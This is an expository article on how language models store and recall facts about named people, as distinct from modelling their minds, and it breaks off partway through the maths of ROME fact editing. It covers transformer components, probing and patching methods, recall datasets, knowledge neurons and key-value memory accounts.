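# How language models recall facts about people, and how this differs from modelling a person's mind

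## Stored facts about a person and active models of a person's mind

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Much of that text is about people, and a trained model can give the birthplaces, professions and published opinions of many of them without consulting an outside source. Researchers call this ability factual recall. Models can often also answer a different kind of question, such as what a character in a short story mistakenly believes after missing an important event, though studies disagree about how reliably they do so.

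When a name appears in the input, a language model may produce a sentence about what that person thinks in either of two ways. It may retrieve *stored person knowledge*, which means facts about a named person that training fixed in the network's weights, including recorded facts about what that person thought. Or it may use *active modelling of a person*, which means working out and updating, as the network runs, what a person believes, wants or would say in the situation that the text describes.

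A model's answer rarely shows whether the model recalled a stored fact about a person or modelled that person's mind. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal workings of neural networks), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations. Researchers therefore need to examine the computation to tell recall from modelling.

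The difference matters partly for moral reasons. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called harm that an AI does to beings inside its own computation "mind crime". Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), give the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology, then quickly destroys them. John Danaher writes in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that if the simulated humans have experiences, this could be as bad as a moral catastrophe in the outside world. The simulation need not match any real individual exactly, as long as it has experiences of its own. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. On that view, a detailed running model of someone's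 thinking is a better candidate for a mind than the retrieval of a birthplace, which is a very poor one. Even a conscious model of a person might not suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, points out that a conscious system could lack a model of itself or have no experiences that feel bad. Evidence that a language model is merely recalling a fact therefore weakens the worry in that case, but evidence of active modelling would not confirm it.

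### Four things a model can do with Charles Darwin

The correct continuation of the prompt "Charles Darwin's birthplace was" is "Shrewsbury". Interpretability researchers split such a fact into a subject (Charles Darwin), a relation (place of birth) and an attribute (Shrewsbury). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, but the attribute has to come from the model's weights. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, similarly observes that when a model writes a biography of the basketball player Michael Jordan, the name triggers recall and the content comes from the weights.

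When a model continues "Darwin's explanation for the way species change was natural" with "selection", it reports something Darwin thought, but it can produce this fact in the same way as it produces his birthplace. The subject is still Darwin, the relation is now "theory he held", and the attribute is natural selection. An encyclopedia contains the same statement, and nobody supposes that the encyclopedia is modelling Darwin. A stored fact about a person's opinions is therefore stored person knowledge. Anyone who searches a model's internals for information about Darwin's opinions will very probably find some, but this shows only that the training text discussed them.

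Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is active in someone's mind, and dispositional when the person holds it without currently thinking of it. Beckmann suggests that associations in a model's weights resemble dispositional beliefs, and that features active during a run resemble occurrent ones. These would be the model's beliefs about Darwin, not Darwin's own beliefs or a simulation of Darwin holding them. Recall turns the dispositional kind into the occurrent kind when Darwin's name triggers the association and "natural selection" becomes active in the network. Recall therefore predicts activity about Darwin's opinions, so that activity alone is not evidence of anything more than recall.

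Suppose a prompt says that Darwin puts a beetle in the left drawer of his desk and goes for a walk, that his son Francis moves it to the right drawer while Darwin is out, and that Darwin then comes back to fetch it. Where Darwin will look first depends on the story, and no biography contains the answer. He will look in the left drawer because he didn't see Francis move the beetle, but if he had watched from the doorway, he would look in the right one. Changing his name to "Bob" would hardly matter. The answer to a question about Darwin's birthplace does depend on the name, and no story about drawers would change it.

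A correct answer about the beetle is still weak evidence that a model tracks what characters believe. Puzzles of this type are based on the Sally-Anne test, a well-known psychology experiment, and a model might solve them through superficial statistical association. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the internal computation as well as the answers, and found a systematic mechanism for tracking characters' beliefs.

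Finally, a user can ask the model to speak as Darwin. This case is the hardest of the four to classify because the model can draw on several sources at once. It can repeat Darwin's recorded opinions and imitate Victorian prose. If the user asks about something Darwin never discussed, it may also have to infer what he would have said. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a model that plays Darwin in 1882 and denies any knowledge of DNA, and reports that such prompting changes the model's statements but has little effect on its internal representation of what is true.

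The moral worry also comes closest to ordinary use in role-play. Bostrom and Shulman think a well-off digital actor could permissibly play a character in pain, as human actors do. They make an exception for "method acting" that creates, inside the digital mind, a model of the character that itself suffers while the actor feels no discomfort. The two performances could look the same to an audience. A moving speech in Darwin's voice could likewise involve a lot of recall and very little modelling, or the reverse.

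### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that most text-generating models use. A reader needs to understand only a few of its parts to follow the research on recall.

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a token position; it adds something to it, in two steps:

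$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ entering layer $l$, and $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ contains the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The equations omit a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a stable range. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Because each component only adds to it, at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components.

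The attention term moves information between positions. It is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, and a single head computes

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j^{l-1}\, W_{OV}$$

where $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies, and the weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive numbers, adding up to one, that determine where it copies from. The head calculates those weights afresh for every input, by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can draw on. At the end of "Charles Darwin's birthplace was", for instance, a head might place most of its weight on "Darwin" and bring information from there to the last position.

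The sum includes only the current position and earlier ones, so the vector at "Darwin" cannot depend on the word "birthplace", which comes later in the sentence. If the network gathers facts about Darwin at his name, it does so before it has any indication of which one will be relevant.

The MLP term, which some authors call the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another learned matrix:

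$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the layer's neurons. In a typical transformer the MLP layers hold about twice as many weights as the attention heads, according to Beckmann.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Apart from the rescaling, the score for "Shrewsbury" is a sum of separate contributions from every head, every MLP layer and the original token vector, so researchers can calculate how much each one directly raised or lowered the score.

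Beckmann shows how the parts work together in an idealised example, the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers merge the two names into a representation of the man, then add what the weights associate with him, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Another head carries this information to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball".

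In this example the same MLP layers combine (two names into one person) and retrieve (the person's sport), which raises the question of whether there is any firm line between working something out and looking it up. Beckmann admits that the mathematics does not draw one. Read column by column, a matrix holds patterns, and each output number measures how well the input fits one of them. Read row by row, it holds stored content, and each input number decides how much of one row enters the output. The arithmetic is identical under both readings. As a possible way out Beckmann proposes a ratio for each output feature $k$:

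$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight that connects input feature $i$ to it. A value near 1 means that a single input does almost all the work, as it would if "Charles Darwin" alone brought up "naturalist", and this suggests retrieval. A value near 0 means that many inputs shape the output together, and this suggests combination. Whether trained networks divide neatly along this scale is an open empirical question.

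Even if they do, the ratio classifies only individual steps, and both tasks contain steps of both kinds. Recalling Darwin's birthplace also involves combining "Charles" with "Darwin", and answering the beetle question also involves retrieving what a drawer is. Distinguishing stored knowledge about a person from active modelling of their mind therefore has to take in the whole path to the answer, particularly whether its content comes from training text about the person or from the situation in the prompt.

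### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the person in a sentence is a scientist. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a highly accurate probe shows that the vectors correlate with the property, but gives no evidence that the network uses that information to make its predictions.

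Researchers can also read a vector from a middle layer through the model's own output vocabulary. They multiply the vector by $W_U$, skipping the remaining layers, and see which tokens score highest. This method, called the logit lens, can show the layer at which "Shrewsbury" first becomes the highest-scoring token. In some models it produces implausible lists, so researchers train a small correction to apply before the multiplication.

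In ablation, the experimenter disables a head, an MLP layer or a neuron by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average output over many prompts, and then checks whether the model still answers "Shrewsbury". Zeros can push the network into states that it never enters in normal use, so some of the damage is hard to interpret. Other components can also compensate for the loss, so the model may give the same answer even if the disabled component normally helps produce it.

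Activation patching replaces an internal vector instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the model on "Marie Curie's birthplace was", saves a vector, and inserts it at the same place during a run on the Darwin prompt. If the output changes from "Shrewsbury" to "Warsaw", the vector carried something the answer depends on. Causal tracing, a form of patching widely used in research on factual recall, damages the subject's name and then restores one internal state at a time.

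Individual neurons are often a poor unit of study because most respond to inputs with no apparent connection. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting the features overlap. To try to separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rebuilds a vector from a large set of components, only a few of which may be active at once. They hope each component will stand for one recognisable thing. The reconstruction is never perfect, and Barez and colleagues list further failures, including components that never activate, duplicates, and components that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

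Barez and colleagues sort methods by whether they describe a network or intervene in it. Probes and the logit lens are descriptive, showing what can be decoded from a vector. Ablation and patching are interventions, so they support causal claims. Researchers can also use a probe to intervene, by altering the vector along the direction the probe found and observing the effect on the output. They consider an intervention that changes the answer much weaker support than a precise identification of the mechanism behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that interventions establish what is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour only on a specified range of inputs. A result about the birthplaces of famous scientists may not hold for their opinions, or for people who appear in the training text a few dozen times.

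For the question about Darwin, patching can locate different kinds of information depending on which two prompts are used. Swapping a vector between a Darwin prompt and a Curie prompt shows where the network holds information that depends on the name. Swapping one between the story in which Darwin goes for a walk and the story in which he watches from the doorway shows where the network tracks what he has seen.

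## Choosing people and facts whose recall can be tested

A test of recall needs facts that the model could get right only by having stored them. Otherwise, an experimenter who traces the model's internal activity may be tracing a guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden.

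### CounterFact and guessing from names

Many studies of recall start from a dataset called CounterFact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test whether they could overwrite a model's facts. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops just before the attribute. To study recall, researchers keep only the facts that their model completes correctly. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,209 facts remain.

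A model can complete a fact correctly without recalling it. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL might have used a shortcut to complete 510 of the 1,209 facts. The wording of the prompt was enough to suggest the answer in 335 of these, the person's name in 155, and either one in 20. For instance, the model gives "Giuseppe Angeli" Italian citizenship, and would probably do the same for any Giuseppe. The check for names applied to only 205 facts, all about people, and flagged the great majority of them. In addition, 365 facts, including some of the 510, concern subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that GPT-2 XL had probably never memorised the facts. That leaves about 478 facts, or 40 per cent, as likely cases of recall.

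Some prompts give the answer away even without the subject's name. "Professionally plays the sport of ice" leads to "hockey" whoever the subject is. In 22 cases, scrambling the subject's name made the expected answer more probable. The prompt "Darwin's explanation for the way species change was natural" also gives the answer away, because "selection" would be a likely next word even if "His" replaced "Darwin's". A better prompt about Darwin's opinions would stop before "natural".

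Saynova and colleagues proposed PRISM, a procedure that uses three tests to distinguish exact recall of a fact from shortcuts, guesswork, and ordinary text continuation that states no fact.

1. The prediction must be the right type of answer, such as a place name after "was born in".
2. The model must be consistent. The same answer has to appear among its top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt; an answer that appears for only one rewording counts as guesswork.
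3. No shortcut may explain the answer. The experimenter asks the model in which country or city the name is common, and separately replaces the name with "He" or "She". If the answer is still among the top ten predictions in either case, the fact is out. So is any fact whose answer overlaps with the subject's name.

For exact recall, the answer must also be correct and the subject must score above 1,000 on a measure of Wikipedia page views. Across seven relations, Saynova and colleagues kept only 191 facts for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2. The lists differ because the models have stored different things, so a list made for one model is not valid for another.

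The filters also miss some guesses. Saynova and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL invented names and found 1,771 confident predictions that none of the filters flagged. The model placed "Nina Schopenhauer" in philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. I would not count one of their own examples of exact recall, that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, because Ong is a common surname there.

Sloppy selection can also make the results of later experiments misleading. Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on a mixture of examples, only a third of which were exact recall. The averaged results showed the pattern typical of exact recall, although the other two thirds did not show it when traced separately.

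### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by inventing the people. Their dataset, bioS, contains 100,000 individuals with unique names and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They drew the first five at random and independently, so none of the five can be predicted from the name or the other four. The city of work is where the employer has its headquarters, so it cannot be used as an independent fact. One of the people is Anya Briar Forger, born in Princeton on October 2, 1996. A model trained from scratch on these biographies can learn her birthplace only from the sentences about her.

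Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model on biographies of a group of people, then on questions and answers about half of them, and tested it on questions about the other half. With one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99 per cent accuracy when given the original text, but it answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6 per cent.

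In the model trained on a single biography per person, a linear probe could identify the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the text reached the word just before it. The model had apparently linked the employer to the combination of details that came before it, such as the birth date and university, rather than to Anya. In the model trained on varied biographies, linear probes identified all six attributes with almost perfect accuracy when the text had given only the person's name.

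A model can therefore reproduce a sentence about someone without being able to answer a question about them, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing from the weights. For this reason, researchers usually test each fact in several wordings. Questions about real famous people are easier for a model to answer because the web describes them in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when they varied the biographies of a "celebrity" group only, the model also got better at answering questions about people with a single biography.

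### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that has learned that Anya was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 cannot necessarily name her when given that place and date. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in a companion part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge manipulation, gave their models all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when training included varied biographies and, from the start, similar questions. It improved only when the training text put some of the attributes before the name. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry in their tests, giving the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent.

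Researchers call this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that testing for it requires a relation with a proper inverse. "Darwin was a naturalist" does not qualify, because "the naturalist" need not be Darwin.

Allen-Zhu and Li blamed left-to-right training for models' difficulty with reversal. Later work partly supports this, as models that learn by filling in hidden words do better at reversal. However, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that the improvement depends on training that makes the model predict the original subject. Their probes suggest that such models store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries, so even successful reversal is little evidence that a model has a single idea of the person.

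Models can also fail to calculate with facts they have stored. After training on 10,000 examples, the models of Allen-Zhu and Li classified people's birth months as even or odd with only about 76 per cent accuracy, although they could give the month almost perfectly. When trained to write the month down first, they reached 94 per cent. These results are from 2023, and a model that writes out its reasoning can get round this limit, but they are still a good reason to keep recall prompts simple, with the name first, one attribute requested and no calculation. If a model failed to identify "the naturalist born in Shrewsbury", that would be weak evidence about what it has stored under Darwin's name.

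### How a model comes to know a person

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked, from the first training step, how language models learned invented biographies. To rule out memorised sentences, they tested each person with wordings the model had never seen for that person. They also calculated a "no knowledge" baseline, the best score a model can get if it has learned how common each attribute is but nothing about individuals. With 200 equally common birth cities, for example, that model would be right 0.5 per cent of the time. A model that reliably scores above the baseline has learned something about particular people.

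The model learned in three stages. It quickly picked up general statistics, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. Its performance then stalled at the baseline for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to connect individuals with their attributes only after this stall.

Zucchet and colleagues took the attention patterns from a model that had already passed through the stall and imposed them on a new model during training, and the new model did not stall. They infer that, during the stall, a model learns to direct attention to the person's name, which it needs to do to learn efficiently which facts belong to which person.

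As soon as the model began to recall facts about people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in that data. Its confidence was lower on average for the people who weren't in the data, but a fluent, specific answer still doesn't prove recall.

How many people fit into a model? Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a further part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge capacity, measured this in bits. Leaving out the name, the 67,200 birth dates, 300 universities, 263 employers, 200 birth cities, 100 majors and two pronouns combine into about 212 trillion possible biographies. Call this number $S_0$. Specifying one person takes $\log_2 S_0 \approx 47.6$ bits. For a model with $P$ weights trained on $N$ people, the capacity ratio is

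$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[\log_2 (N_0 S_0) - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right]$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's prediction errors on names and attributes. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts these errors into bits. Better predictions increase the number of bits credited to the model.

The ratio peaked at about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and at about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, the facts about 100,000 people would fit in only about 3 million weights. The model that answered 9.7 per cent of questions had 124 million weights, so a lack of space cannot explain its failure.

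Removing every MLP layer did not change the ratio at 1,000 exposures, but it cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100 exposures. Attention layers can evidently store facts about people too, at least when the model is trained without MLP layers.

Later estimates vary with the material. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per weight using random strings, which have no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports roughly 0.8 bits per weight for random labels. I'm confident that capacity is roughly proportional to model size, but I think the number of bits per weight depends heavily on the set-up.

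### Why obscure people drop out

Real models learn about people from a small part of a very large body of text, and the size of that part can strongly affect how much they learn. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mixture or less, but at 40 per cent it got 80 per cent of the facts right. For a model with 70 million weights, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 25 per cent and began to climb steadily only above 30 per cent.

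More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20 per cent share, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing from them. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity uses it where it reduces prediction error most, so it doesn't store facts about people who are rarely mentioned. Deleting people can therefore increase the total number of facts learned. When the researchers removed half of the biographies from one dataset, the remaining people came up more often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37 per cent.

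The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with its size $M$:

$$f_{\text{thres}} \sim \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly prediction error on web text falls as models grow. The predicted exponent was 1.283 and the measured one 1.152, which is fairly close. On the measured figure, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts a little less than half as common. Gu and colleagues found a similar relationship for real facts in three families of released models, with Wikipedia page views standing in for frequency.

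How obscure a person is therefore depends on the model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not recall noticeably more than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably identify computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Citation counts were an imperfect guide, though, because models could answer very differently about two researchers with similar counts, so an experimenter has to test recall of each person on the model under study.

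### Four groups of people to compare

A usable test set needs famous people, obscure people, invented people whom the model has learned about, and names it has never seen. The questions and their wording should be the same for all four groups, and the names should be similar in origin and length.

The famous group provides the clear cases of recall. Each fact should pass the PRISM tests, and specific answers are better than broad ones because a model may guess England from Darwin's name, but is unlikely to guess Shrewsbury unless it has learned about him. Facts with only a few possible answers, such as an athlete's sport, need a larger sample because lucky guesses are common. The group should also include recorded opinions, because experimenters are most likely to mistake recall of these for modelling a person's mind.

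Obscure people show what happens when a model recalls little or nothing about a real person. For example, GPT-2 XL suggested that Joseph Clay, who came from Philadelphia, was from Ohio. To distinguish slight knowledge from none, Li required models to name a researcher's field and something checkable, such as a paper or a co-author, and excluded names that several researchers share. A refusal should not count as a lack of knowledge, because safety training can make a model withhold stored facts.

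Invented people included in the model's training data are the cleanest group, because the experimenter knows every fact the data contains about them. The safest way to create them is to train a small model from scratch. Adding them to a finished model is riskier, because Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new people quickly damaged the model's recall of the old ones, and that mixing in the old biographies repaired this only partly. An experimenter who adds people this way should therefore retest the famous group afterwards. I would also give each invented person a few arbitrary opinions, assigned at random like the birth cities. Existing datasets contain no such opinions, and including them would let researchers see what pure recall of an opinion looks like inside the network.

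Testing a model on names it has never seen measures guessing, since the model will often answer questions about them anyway. Saynova and colleagues generated such names and checked them against Wikidata, a large public database, though this catches only exact matches. It is best to avoid famous surnames, for the same reason as in the Schopenhauer case. Some models have internal features that respond differently to known and unknown names. If a pattern of activity appears equally for Charles Darwin and a made-up Victorian naturalist, it can't be recall of facts about Darwin. It might reflect a stereotype of Victorian naturalists or a response to something else in the prompt.

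## How MLP layers can store facts as key-value pairs

Researchers looking for where a model's weights store a fact, such as Darwin's birthplace, have mostly searched the MLP layers. The leading idea is that an MLP layer works like a lookup table. When the vector entering the layer matches a stored pattern (the key), the layer adds the content stored with it (the value) to the residual stream. In one version of this idea, each neuron holds its own key and value. In the other, a key is a pattern of activity across all the neurons in the layer, and many facts share the same weights.

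### One key and one value for each neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the ordinary formula for an MLP layer and write it out neuron by neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$ contains the input weights of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ contains its output weights. These keys are unrelated to the key vectors of attention heads. The layer takes the dot product of the incoming vector $x$ with $k_i$, which is large when the two point in similar directions. The function $f$ turns negative results into zero, so a neuron whose key doesn't match has zero activation. The layer then multiplies $v_i$ by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If some neuron's key matched the vector at the end of "Charles Darwin" and its value pointed towards "Shrewsbury",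 that neuron would store Darwin's birthplace.

The formula only rearranges the layer's computation, so it holds for every MLP layer of this type, whether or not the layer acts as a memory. To show that the layers do act as memories, Geva and colleagues had to show that the keys match recognisable patterns and that the values contain suitable information to add when those patterns appear.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. It sampled ten neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of a neuron's passages. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered between 65 and 80 per cent of the passages.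 In the first nine layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning, including a neuron that responded to text about television shows.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to find each value's highest-scoring token, then compared it with the word that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the higher layers, the share of matches rose to only 3.5 per cent, though this is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. The lower layers may represent words differently from the output, in which case the test would miss whatever their values contain.

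A layer's output usually combines contributions from many neurons. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token that the whole layer ranked highest was not ranked highest by any single neuron. When a neuron's top token matched the layer's, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of" in 60 per cent of cases. Individual neurons therefore seem to store some frequent phrases, but the experiment did not test facts about named people.

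Many current models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, use a slightly different layer. As *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) explains, each neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of two comparisons:

$$f(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x)$$

The layer's output is still a sum of values weighted by activations, so the key-value reading carries over, along with its practical problems. *MemoryLLM* (2026) points out that the vectors entering an MLP layer can change a lot with context, and that researchers have to search through text by hand to find what a key responds to.

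### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to facts. They used BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, and 27,738 facts in several wordings each. To find the neurons behind a fact, they gradually raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal level $\bar w$ and added up the effect on $P$, the probability of the correct answer:

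$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

A high score means that the answer depends heavily on the neuron. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across most wordings of a fact, to exclude those that respond only to a particular phrasing. They called these knowledge neurons and found an average of 4.13 per fact. This number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact.

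They found three neurons for one of the facts, that the footballer Cao Yunding was born in Shanghai. The sentence "Cao Yunding was born in Shanghai in November 1989" activated these neurons at 3.58 on average. A phrase that described Cao as a midfielder for the club Shanghai Shenhua averaged −0.31, although it contained both his name and the city's name. The neurons apparently responded to the birthplace relation as well as to the person and the city.

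When Dai and colleagues set the knowledge neurons of a fact to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29 per cent on average. Doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Suppressing neurons chosen only for being very active lowered it by just 1.5 per cent, so the method does find neurons that affect the answer. However, a fall of 29 per cent would take an answer from a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which may well leave it as the most probable answer.

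Some of these neurons seem to be tied to a relation rather than to any one person. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Dai and colleagues set the output weights of the 20 neurons that came up most often for birthplaces to zero. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the answers, rose by 107 per cent for birthplaces but by only 1 per cent for other relations. The researchers measured the neurons at the blank where the answer appears, not at the person's name, so a neuron there might help produce the word "Shanghai" after other parts of the network have already retrieved the fact.

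Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by rewriting the output weights of about four neurons. The model ranked the new answer first in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. The technique did much worse in GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues used it to insert false facts. The share of cases in which the model preferred the false answer rose only from 22.2 to 28.7 per cent.

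In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. They looked for the neurons that make BERT write "those horses" rather than "that horses", and found one for singular words and another for plural ones. Grammar was about as easy to localise as facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers. Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but changed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices. Suppression also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often comes before plural nouns but does not require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge, and call the knowledge-neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification".

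Their objection is partly about the definition of knowledge. Even a brittle link between Darwin and Shrewsbury counts as stored knowledge about a person. The more serious problem is that the search finds a few influential neurons for almost any regular behaviour, so finding some for a fact about Darwin is weak evidence that those neurons store the fact.

### The whole output matrix as one memory

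Meng and colleagues treat the layer's output matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. Their key $k$ is the list of all the neurons' activations when the model reaches the last token of a name, whereas Geva and colleagues use "key" to mean the fixed input weights of one neuron. The value $v$ is what the layer should add to the residual stream in response to $k$.

Put the keys for many names side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the matching values as the columns of $V$. The output matrix $W$, written here so that it multiplies column vectors, stores them all if

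$$WK \approx V$$

The match is only approximate because a layer may have to store more pairs than it has neurons. Meng and colleagues assume that training has found the $W$ with the smallest total squared error. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

Now suppose someone wants the layer to return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. The task is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that minimises the same error subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The standard method introduces a vector of multipliers, $\Lambda$, to enforce the condition:

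$$L = \tfrac12\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the equation for the original $W$ removes $VK^{\top}$. With $C = KK^{\top}$, what remains is $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Because $C$ is symmetric, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives

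$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Finally, putting this into the condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ determines the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. The change is called rank-one because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the model's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula is the basis of ROME, the method they used to edit facts in GPT-2 XL.

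The same formula gives the side effect on anyone else. For another person with key $k'$, the layer's output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)\,k' = \Lambda\,\bigl(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k'\bigr)$$

The number in brackets measures how much the two keys overlap, once $C$ has taken account of the directions that keys commonly use.

### An example with two naturalists

As an example, consider a tiny layer with two neurons and two outputs. The first output is support for "biology" as a person's field, and the second is support for "music". The layer stores the naturalists Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, and returns $(1, 0)$ for both. To make Darwin a musician, we set $v_* = (0, 1)$. If the sample of text contains many keys spread evenly in all directions, $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out of the formula.

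Suppose first that the keys are perpendicular, with $(1, 0)$ for Darwin and $(0, 1)$ for Wallace. The difference between the new value and the old one is $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$, and the edit is

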